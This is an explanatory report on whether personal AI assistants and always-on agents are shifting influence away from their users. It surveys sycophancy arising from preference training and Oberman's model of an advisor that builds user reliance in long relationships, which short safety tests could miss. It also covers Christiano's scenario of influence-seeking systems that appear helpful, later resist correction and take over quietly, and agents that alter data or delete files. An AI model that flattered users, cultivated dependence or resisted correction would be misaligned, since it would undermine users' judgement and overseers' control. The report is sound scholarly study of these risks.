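# Personal AI assistants: growing influence and human direction

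## What personal AI assistants do and what it means to direct them

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text or carries out tasks for an individual user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse. People use them for help with tax forms, rashes, emails and decisions they have been putting off, and increasingly for errands. Each piece of help is small and the user is free to refuse it, but the combined effect is less clear. People may still determine what these systems do for them, or the systems may have begun to determine part of what people believe and choose.

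ChatGPT shows most clearly how widely AI assistants are used. OpenAI told reporters at the start of December 2026 that it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, as reported by Bloomberg and cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February the company had reported more than 900 million weekly users. It had hoped to reach a billion early in the year but did so later, and US media pointed to stronger competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The share of users who pay has also grown, but it is unclear by how much, because the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February excluded business plans and the new total includes them (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

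### From answers to errands

Keverenge (2026) recalls in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that people first opened ChatGPT when they needed an answer, and they had to do whatever came next themselves. They could use the same product for advice, asking both what a fixed-rate mortgage is and whether to get one. But a good answer to the second question depends on what the borrower cares about, which the assistant has to ask about or guess.

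Acting for users did require new products. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an early agent, to its Pro subscribers in the United States. An agent is an assistant that carries out multi-step tasks itself, using the user's accounts, files or tools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator had its own web browser, where it could read pages, type, click and scroll. Six months later the company built it into ChatGPT and gave it a whole computer to work with. The sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) include planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, and turning an analysis of three competitors into slides.

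The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents for office teams, dating from spring 2026, that have access to a team's files, code and tools. They also have a persistent memory, a store of information that outlasts any single conversation. This memory is a significant change because users who must say what they want each time get a chance to reconsider, whereas an assistant with memory carries forward an earlier guess about what the user wants, and the user may never look at that guess again.

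In the autumn of 2026, two companies released agents that run continuously. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, most of it free to use, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that both run on dedicated computers in the cloud. A user gives a dot a goal, and the dot works towards it without instructions at every step, often alongside several other projects. It can use more than 4,000 apps, learns the user's preferences from feedback, and keeps track of a job when the conversation moves from ChatGPT to a workplace chat such as Slack. When it has no task, it searches the user's connected apps for something useful to do, but it cannot send or change anything while searching.

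Unlike an ordinary chatbot, a dot can raise a question before its user does. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent spotted the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for him to approve it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. Keverenge describes a demonstration in which a dot works out that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one and approves the order. This is a real and convenient choice, but it is limited to the two meals the dot suggested, when the town presumably offers more.

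OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December and is making them the default for large business customers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords and that American subscribers can let ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval. She also reports that OpenAI is preparing to give dots email addresses and let them attend meetings. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, tapped a tab in the app, gave her dot no instructions, and began to receive observations that amazed her. OpenAI says in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that users supply the goals and define what a dot may do alone. For now, only a minority of users have access to dots, because OpenAI offers them only on paid plans and, by Faisal's calculation, about one weekly user in twelve pays.

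### How an assistant learns what to say

Developers train an assistant rather than writing its answers in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Claude, outlines the usual sequence. It starts with a large language model, which is a program with an enormous number of internal settings, and a very large body of text. Training adjusts the settings so that the model gets better at predicting how a passage continues. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of common opinion. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because its training has not yet rewarded it for being useful to the person typing.

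Human ratings supply that. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. They cannot rate every answer the model will produce, so the developer trains another model, the preference model, to predict what they would like. The preference model gives each answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. The assistant can then learn from these predictions without people rating each answer. It produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

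A known side effect of this is that an assistant can become sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because raters like agreement. Raters also judge an answer shortly after reading it and cannot know how the advice turned out a year later. Sharma and colleagues note that most collections of ratings capture such short-term preferences. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to displace the user's own judgement.

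Developers now also write a specification of how the assistant should behave, which some of them call a constitution. They use the document to generate artificial training examples and train the model on those. A company that wants its assistant to lay out several options before recommending one can write that in the document instead of hoping that raters happen to reward it. The document supplements ratings, which still play a central part in shaping the assistant's habits.

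Any of this can give an assistant a lean, a tendency to favour one of several defensible options. For example, one manufacturer may appear far more often than its rivals in the training text, raters may have preferred answers that named a winner, or the specification may contain a sentence about price. A lean can arise without anyone intending it, and the user sees only the recommendation.

### Who decides when a person approves

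Take a purchasing manager at a furniture maker who needs a new supplier of hinges. She asks her assistant to find one. It turns up forty firms, drops thirty-five, ranks the remaining five and recommends the firm at the top, with a paragraph of reasons. She reads the paragraph, glances at the runner-up and approves. (The scene is close to real products: OpenAI has tested specialist dots on procurement inside the company, according to Riley.)

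Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an assistant. She knowingly delegated the search and the sorting, but it is less clear whether she also delegated the decision. It helps to have separate terms for these possibilities.

An assistant's influence is the difference it makes to what a person believes, values or does, compared with what would have happened without it. If the manager would have picked the same firm after two days of telephone calls, the assistant saved her two days but did not influence which firm she picked. If she would have picked another firm, the assistant did influence her choice, but that doesn't mean she lost anything. She may have got better hinges from a firm she had never heard of.

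Researchers can't observe what a buyer would have chosen if the assistant had leaned the other way, so they compare groups. The flip rate is how much more often people choose an option when their assistant leans towards it than when it leans against it. Suppose two hundred buyers face the same five suppliers, and the assistant leans towards one firm for a hundred of them and against it for the rest. If 60 buyers in the first group and 35 in the second choose that firm, the flip rate is 25 percentage points. A rate of zero means the lean makes no difference to how often buyers choose the firm, while a rate of 100 means every buyer follows it.

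The manager also has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Real authority is effective control over which option wins, whoever has the right to choose. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, an executive at the firm Innovative Solutions, describes nearly the same scene, with a procurement director and a ranked list of suppliers. Bader argues that by the time the director approves, the system has already determined what deserves her attention and which option comes first, so much of the choosing is over. Her signature identifies who is accountable, but not who shaped the choice. Bader's article is an opinion piece and has no data on how often approvals are hollow. He also moves rather quickly from a system that arranges the options to one that chooses, since catalogues, brokers and junior colleagues have always arranged options for the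 people who sign.

A better test of the manager's control is whether she would have approved the fifth firm if the assistant had put it first, with an equally fluent paragraph. If so, she has almost no control, even though she did sign. The ranking, or whoever set its criteria, determines the choice. If she would have held back because she knows that the fifth firm delivers late and that late hinges stop her production line, she has real authority, even when she agrees with the assistant at once.

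Human direction is the broader condition in which people's own aims and judgements determine what assistants do, and people can notice and correct departures from those aims. People can delegate a great deal and still meet this condition. A manager who approves most rankings unread, but examines every tenth one closely and rewrites her instructions when she finds a fault, is arguably more in charge than a colleague who reads every recommendation but cannot find out which firms the assistant dropped.

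### Changed habits, lost skills and trusted experts

Sharma and colleagues give the most careful account of how a person could lose out in such an exchange. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead the resident to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead leave the facts undistorted but push the resident, without their noticing, to rank economic need above a landscape they care about. Or the resident might understand and value the forest but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates their position.

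Technology can change people's behaviour, as it is usually meant to, without leaving them less in charge. A manager who used to ring three suppliers and now compares forty is no less in charge if the comparison is accurate and the order fits her aims. Greater effectiveness is a poor guide to whether someone is in charge. A buyer may place twice as many orders as before, each in line with priorities that she absorbed from the assistant and would reject on reflection.

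Lost skills are a harder case. People who have satellite navigation lose the ability to find their way by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues do not count this as disempowerment. They think a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on it. The manager can forget how to lay out a comparison table without harm, but if she forgets how to tell a sound quotation from a bad one, she loses a skill she needs to catch the assistant's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, so under their definition she is not yet disempowered while the recommendations happen to be good. However, human direction requires that she can notice a departure, and she has already lost some of that ability.

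Deferring to an expert, as children do with parents and patients do with doctors, often isn't surrender, though it can look like it. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to distinguish potential disempowerment from actual disempowerment. A doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health, so every consultation has the potential to disempower the patient. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers to be their best interest. Because of this risk, medicine trains doctors in ethics and makes patient autonomy one of its central principles. The same reasoning applies to the hinges. The manager's reliance on the ranking shows that the assistant could lead her astray, but not whether it does.

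People can lose direction of their assistants through manipulation, but also through ordinary mistakes. The resident's public comment could misstate their view because of a simple error. A hurried manager could follow a ranking with an accidental flaw, which an audit that looked only for deceit would miss. Manipulation also doesn't always succeed, since the manager keeps direction if she sees through a manipulative pitch.

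All this concerns one person in one situation. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. Sharma and colleagues take the idea from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors, who argue that as AI displaces people from central roles in society, people lose their means of keeping its institutions in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the individual and societal scales. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects the values of the people on them less well than unaided work would, more and more important work will drift from what people want, even with a person on every team.

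Observers who agree on all these terms still disagree about what is happening. Some think the assistants themselves are gaining influence, as people accept many small suggestions that together determine what people and institutions believe and decide. Others think users remain in charge, because their own aims and judgements still determine what they ask for, accept and turn down. Still others think the power to direct assistants is passing from users to the companies and states that tune them.

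## The view that influence is accumulating in the assistants

Those who think influence is accumulating in the assistants don't have to suppose that any assistant wants it. Their argument starts from an ordinary observation: the advice is usually good, so people ask for more of it and check less of it. From there it extends to firms, governments and eventually the future of humanity. The strongest version has six premises:

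1. Good advice rewards further delegation.
2. Delegation reduces practice and checking.
3. Developers train assistants on what users approve in the moment, which differs from what serves those users.
4. Competition punishes people and firms that delegate less.
5. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
6. The losses reinforce one another and may become irreversible.

Researchers have measured parts of this for individuals, such as how students perform after losing access to an assistant and which conversations users rate highly. The premises about competition and institutions and the claim that the losses could become irreversible rest mostly on argument.

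### Where the argument comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the core of the view in *What failure looks like* (2019), more than three years before ChatGPT. He argued that trial and error can improve attempts to get a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to see whether he did, but cannot do the same for helping Bob work out whether he should. No quick measurement shows whether Alice's victory would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to favour goals that are easy to measure, such as reported life satisfaction, over the goals they stand in for, such as a good life.

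At first people would notice when a measure went wrong and fix it. If a police force reduced complaints by discouraging people from complaining, someone would find out and change the target. But as the systems grew more complex, these fixes would become too hard for people to work out unaided, and they would hand the work to more systems that pursue measurable goals. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". People would really get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, while human intentions had less and less influence on society's direction.

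Kulveit and five co-authors coined the term "gradual disempowerment" in a January 2025 paper and published a conference version, *Position*, later that year. They make six claims. The economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by supplying the labour and thought these systems need. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, economic power can be used to gain political influence, which brings more economic power. Together these changes could leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and his co-authors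 consider an existential catastrophe.

Christiano worries that systems will pursue poor substitutes for what people want, while Kulveit and his co-authors worry that people will become unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues point out that people could lose influence by becoming unnecessary even if their own beliefs and values stayed intact, because they would lack the means to get what they wanted.

A personal essay from 2026 applies the argument to one ordinary user. Its author asked a phone where to eat, enjoyed the meal, and later that week had trouble telling the decisions they had made from those they had only approved, including a choice between two vendors' quotes and a reworded email. Each approval was sensible, but through them the author handed over a good deal of judgement without ever agreeing to do so. The author put the chance that successful delegation reinforces itself at about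 80%, and the chance that this adds up to meaningful long-term disempowerment at perhaps 40%. The evidence also supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Why good advice leads to less checking

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) described the mechanism long before people could delegate to chatbots. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they explained why bosses who may overrule their subordinates so often rubber-stamp their proposals. A boss who hasn't studied the options would do worse by picking blindly than by accepting the suggestion of a subordinate who has, provided their aims are not too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

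Aghion and Tirole wrote about organisations run by people, so applying their model to assistants is only an illustration. Put the purchasing manager and her hinges in the boss's place. Let E be the probability that she learns for herself which supplier is best. Learning this costs her effort worth E²/2, so each further increase in certainty costs more than the last. The assistant finds a supplier to recommend with probability e, and its choice suits her with probability a. A suitable supplier is worth 1 to her, and an unsuitable one, or none at all, is worth 0. If she has done the research, she picks the best supplier. Otherwise she accepts the assistant's recommendation, if it has one. Her expected gain is:

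E + (1 − E)ae − E²/2

Raising E helps her only in the cases where the assistant would have failed her, so the benefit of a little more effort is 1 − ae. The cost of a little more effort is E. She does best where the two are equal:

E = 1 − ae

Now suppose the assistant's choices suit her 90% of the time (a = 0.9), and a new version is much better at finding suppliers, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95.

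| | Older assistant (e = 0.5) | Newer assistant (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the best option herself (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| The assistant settles the decision | 22.5% | 81% |
| Neither finds an option | 22.5% | 4% |
| She ends up with a suitable supplier | 75% | 88% |
| She ends up with an unsuitable supplier | 2% | 8% |
| Her gain after the cost of effort | 0.60 | 0.87 |

She made no mistake in cutting her own research, which had become a poor use of her time, and she is considerably better off. The assistant now settles about four decisions in five. More unsuitable suppliers get through, but the orders it rescues far outnumber them. The assistant's good advice led her to delegate more and therefore check less, without any laziness or deceit.

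The result depends on her knowing how well the assistant's choices suit her. Suppose the share that suits her drops from 90% to 50% after an update and she doesn't notice. She still researches only 14.5% of her orders, which gives her few chances to notice, and her gain falls to 0.54, less than she had with the older assistant. If she had noticed, she would have researched 52.5% of her orders and kept a gain of 0.61. In the model, a bad supplier is also no worse than none. If a bad supplier harmed her as much as a good one benefits her, she would research 24% of orders with the newer assistant, up from 14.5% but still far below 55%.

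Aghion and Tirole list several other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgent decisions. People with full inboxes already face both, and an agent that works on several projects at once will give them more to approve. In the manager's case, making effort twice as burdensome halves her research.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model built for AI advice. A person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone, which takes effort. It is rational to accept whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds the person's own chance minus an allowance for the effort saved. If that allowance is ten percentage points, someone who would be right 85% of the time should accept advice that is right 78% of the time. So people may have reason to delegate even when they are more likely than the AI to be right.

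### The loop over time

These models describe a single decision. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance grows over many decisions. Call the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. In each round a fraction δ of this reliance fades, while the advisor's messages win over a fraction η of the behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice:

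next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

As an illustration, if δ is 0.05 and η is 0.10, a person who starts by following the advice 10% of the time follows it 18.5% of the time after one round and eventually levels off at two thirds. Oberman's own example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver still wants to go to the same places but follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

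Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it does leave out the important possibility that people draw their own conclusions from advice. A driver who hears an odd recommendation might infer that there is traffic ahead and take a route that is neither the recommended one nor the one originally planned. People who use advice this way can consult an assistant constantly without simply following it.

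Oberman measures people's power by what they could still secure for themselves whatever an advisor recommended. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, relying on it more never increases the person's power by this measure and generally reduces it, even if all the advice is excellent. Oberman compares this to the republican idea of freedom, on which a person under someone else's arbitrary power is unfree even if that power is never used. Sharma and colleagues instead define disempowerment by its outcomes, so someone who relies on an assistant and always gets the outcome they intended has not been disempowered. Much of the disagreement about contented users of good assistants is over which definition to use, and better data on their behaviour won't settle that.

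Lost practice would strengthen the feedback loop. If the purchasing manager compares suppliers so rarely that doing so comes to take her twice the effort, she researches about 7% of orders instead of 14.5%. If she then has to go back to the older assistant, she researches 27.5% instead of the original 55%, and her gain is 0.53 rather than 0.60, which leaves her worse off than if the newer assistant had never existed.

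There is some evidence of this among students. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface performed better while they had it, but worse than a control group without it. A tutoring version with teacher-informed guidance largely removed this disadvantage, so the harm came at least partly from how the assistant helped. Heydari adds that taking a task back from an assistant does not immediately restore the skill needed to do it. Delegation may also give people practice in supervising, which could offset some of the loss.

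An employer could easily mistake such a decline for a stronger case for the assistant. In an example from Heydari, people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of using AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though people perform worse both with and without it.

It is uncertain how far the student result extends. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether reduced practice leads to lasting skill loss, and for which people and tasks. The evidence that delegation reduces checking is stronger than the evidence that it permanently weakens the ability to check.

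### What users approve and what serves them

Heavy reliance would be less worrying if assistants learned from how their advice turned out rather than from short-term ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more favorable for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user than for the average conversation.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, such as by sending a message, often because they already regretted it. But they still gave above-average ratings when they had adopted a false belief. This makes it harder to rely on feedback to correct the problem, because people who have been misled usually don't know it.

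These ratings are limited evidence because they come from users who chose to give them, they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They took 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that displace the user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. On this evidence, at least one company's training signal doesn't push assistants towards disempowering their users, but it doesn't reliably discourage it either.

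Oberman's model suggests that the pressure to build reliance could depend on how long the relationship lasts. An advisor rewarded for approval in each round can either answer well now or send messages that make the person more reliant later. In short relationships, building reliance isn't worthwhile. In one worked example, the advisor's best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. That threshold applies only to the example, but assistants with persistent memory have much longer relationships with their users than chatbots that start afresh each time. A safety test made up of short conversations could therefore miss reliance-building that appears only in longer relationships. Oberman finds that regularly erasing the advisor's memory removes the incentive, though it can't undo choices the person has already made.

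The mathematics describes an ideal advisor that maximises its reward, which isn't quite how developers train current assistants. For the third premise, researchers have measured only that users often approve of conversations that could lead them astray. The claim that training on this approval makes assistants steadily more disempowering is an inference.

### Why people might not be able to delegate less

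The fourth premise is that people who dislike this influence would put themselves at a disadvantage by using the assistant less, and competition may make that disadvantage too great to accept. A purchasing manager who calls every supplier will place fewer orders than a rival who approves the assistant's rankings without reading them, and her employer will eventually notice. Christiano expected governments to face the same pressure, because states that restrained AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

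The argument about teams from Sharma and colleagues shows how influence could accumulate in the assistants, and a manager's judgement could matter less, while people keep their jobs. If teams of people and assistants win because they are faster, customers and employers will have chosen them for their speed, but these teams will also fit their members' values less well.

Some of the evidence on performance fits this view. Heydari cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did substantially better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. People therefore have a reason to adopt AI, and employers have a reason to remove the person wherever the AI does better alone. Heydari also describes a breast cancer screening trial in which a clinic's AI helped decide which scans needed a second radiologist.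 This cut the reading workload by 44.3% with a similar rate of cancer detection. A clinic that refused such a system would need about 80% more reading time for much the same result.

None of this measures whether organisations that delegate less fail. Companies can also lose out to competitors by delegating carelessly. A furniture maker whose assistant keeps choosing hinges that arrive late, for example, will lose customers. The premise is most convincing for things that customers can't see or don't pay for, such as whether a company's decisions still reflect what its staff believe is right.

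The fifth premise is that people lose influence over institutions when those institutions need fewer of them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to keep them healthy and educated. Officials can refuse an improper order, and a company that treats its staff badly may struggle to hire. These pressures work without a vote. If AI does the work, generates the state's revenue and carries out its orders, people lose this leverage even though their legal rights stay the same.

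People would still have votes and shares, but a right to decide is worth less when its holder can't tell what is going on. This is again the gap between formal and real authority. Christiano imagined investors who own more and more profitable companies and try to use their wealth to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Nobody can test the fifth premise directly, because no modern society has run without needing most of its people. The premise rests on history and on reasoning about incentives, and today's evidence about chatbots does not confirm it.

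### How the losses could become permanent

The sixth premise explains why people might fail to respond to a gradual loss even though they should have plenty of time. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes threats that weaken people's capacity to deal with them. A cult, for example, separates its members from the friends who might help them leave. The paper distinguishes the abilities to notice a problem and work out a solution, to carry the solution out, and to get others to cooperate. Heavy reliance on assistants could affect each of these. People might ask an assistant whether they rely on assistants too much, lack the staff to take a task back, and find that their opponents' arguments and their own come from the same few systems.

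Sharma and colleagues suggest that someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it, and makes the next decision from there. Someone who leaves a job on bad advice, for example, has to decide what to do next without that job, even if they later realize the advice was bad.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt argue that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst outcome, while people still have considerable power but no longer enough to stop the process. They acknowledge that they lack a tight argument that most existential risks take this form. Their examples show that such spirals occur, but people have also responded to many harmful trends in time.

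An existential catastrophe is commonly defined as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a bad social trend becomes one only if its effects are permanent. Extinction would qualify, but people could also survive in comfort with no further say in their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for this kind of disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is therefore not enough. Both conditions could be met without any AI seeking power, if ordinary companies bought useful systems and users accepted good advice until no one could reverse the result.

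AI systems that did seek influence would make matters worse. In the second part of his essay, Christiano notes that training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because a good score would get it used. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He saw some hope in training being gradual, since a system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to scheme.

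Early on, an influence-seeking system would be hard to tell apart from a good one, because it would make itself useful and give reasonable advice so that more people consulted it. The harmless version of the loop begins the same way. If people trusted whichever systems seemed nicest, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. Later, once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, such systems would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano also imagined a takeover without visible violence, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. This second scenario differs from his first in that some of the systems resist correction, whereas in the first people struggle to correct systems that are merely aimed at the wrong thing.

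The likelihood of any of this is a matter of judgement. Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant kept their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10% if current practice continues and 5% with practical, cheap precautions, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. This is one person's estimate, but it shows that someone can take the argument seriously and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

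### Maps, calculators and doctors

The obvious objection is that people have always delegated. They rely on maps for directions, calculators for arithmetic and doctors for prescriptions, and few regret no longer doing sums by hand. Handing over small tasks leaves more time for important ones, so a person who spends less time on dinner may have more for choosing a career.

Defenders of the view reply that earlier tools were limited to narrow tasks. A map can take over navigation and a calculator can take over arithmetic, but neither can take over much else. A general assistant can answer "what should I do?" about a career as well as about dinner. People might use the time saved on small decisions to think about large ones, or they might hand the large ones to the assistant too.

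Their other reply is that old tools tended to fail visibly. A driver with a bad map ends up in the wrong town and learns to distrust the map. A good assistant makes fewer mistakes, and many of them are hard to notice. When it recommends a pleasant restaurant, the user never finds out that the one around the corner would have suited them better, and each pleasant meal gives them another reason not to check the assistant's recommendations.

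Doctors are a harder case for this reply. Their advice covers matters of life and death, and patients often can't tell whether it was right. They can still rely on doctors, largely because medicine has licences, professional duties and second opinions. Something similar might work for assistants. The reply about visible failure is also weak for hinges, since a late delivery stops the production line and the manager soon hears about it. It is strongest for choices that no later event will clearly prove wrong, such as whom to vote for or whether to end a relationship.

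## The view that people remain in charge

Those who think people remain in charge of their AI assistants expect society to handle AI much as it has handled doctors, with institutions that make up for what individuals can't check. They generally accept that people now delegate more and check the results less closely, but they deny that this puts the assistants in control. Their reasons come from the history of technology, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and economics, and some are in tension with each other.

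### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is minor.

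Narayanan and Kapoor separate the development of AI from its spread through society. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and those that do must change their work, their rules and sometimes the law before they benefit much. Each step can only happen so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape the result after a laboratory has finished its work.

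Medicine is one of their examples. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These numbers predate agents like OpenAI's dots and are probably too low now. Doctors still have reason to be cautious, because one who simply passed on a chatbot's diagnosis would risk a malpractice suit and a breach of professional codes.

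Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes how work changes when AI does more of it. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan by writing and debugging code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to answer for. AI is compressing the middle part, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who lifts nothing but controls the machine that does. In these terms, the purchasing manager from the furniture maker still decides what kind of hinge the factory needs and still answers for the hinges that arrive. The assistant has taken over the comparison of forty firms. (Records of coding sessions, which show who plans and who executes, can test whether work really divides this way.)

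Narayanan also has a technical reason to expect people to stay involved. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may succeed on the same 70% every time, in which case an employer can automate those tasks and keep people on the rest. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. Both kinds of agent get the same score on the agent benchmarks his team examined. When the team measured reliability separately, for models that leading companies had released over about two years, it found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, work where mistakes have serious consequences, or run without a person, and can combine any two of these but not all three.

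The best-known objection is that AI will soon improve too fast for any of this to matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The resulting models would be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor claim AI can't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI. A new treatment may need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and an AI can't shorten those trials by improving its own design. They concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

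Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced when set to do open-ended AI research. They acknowledge that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so this is evidence about one kind of research at one time. The two camps have published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they still disagree about the next decade. The AI 2027 camp thinks superintelligence is possible within ten years, while the AI as Normal Technology camp expects gradual growth like that of earlier technologies.

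Another objection accepts that change will be slow, and it is harder to answer in the case of personal assistants. Gradual disempowerment would still leave people without influence, even if it took thirty years instead of three. Personal advice also mostly bypasses the institutions on which the argument depends. A hospital has lawyers and a medical director, but nobody audits a conversation in which someone asks an assistant whether to leave her husband.

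Narayanan and his colleagues can answer that thirty years is long enough to change how AI develops, and that people have more say over this than the technology industry admits. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that replacing workers is only one direction in which AI could develop, and that developers favour it partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. AI could also make people better at their own work. Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions an important source of stability, but say these institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The argument is therefore partly a forecast and partly a plan, and its success depends on people carrying out the plan.

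Narayanan admits that this is hard for an individual. He warns that companies want people to use agents as black boxes, and that those who do will gradually give up control. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. To guard against this, he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and trying out new ways of working. Few people who ask a free chatbot about their tax return will do the same. The normal-technology argument is therefore much stronger for hospitals and law firms than for private decisions, where accountability depends on each user.

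### Choosing the goal

Private users may need less of that discipline if being in charge mainly means choosing the goal. A passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go has directed the journey, even if she sleeps through it. Narayanan makes a similar point about ships. In a rowing boat, the rowers also steer. Once engines moved the ship, steering became a specialised job. People still command modern ships, which can have dozens of roles concerned with where to go and how to get there. On this argument, a user who tells an agent to plan a holiday for under £2,000 is in charge of the holiday, however many steps the agent takes.

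Setting an agent's goal rarely settles how the agent will reach it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026), who studied people working with agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that users who give an agent goals also let it decide how to pursue them. When the agent's work departs from what the user meant, it can alter data, delete files or misallocate resources. Because agents act quickly and across many systems, a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow before anyone checks.

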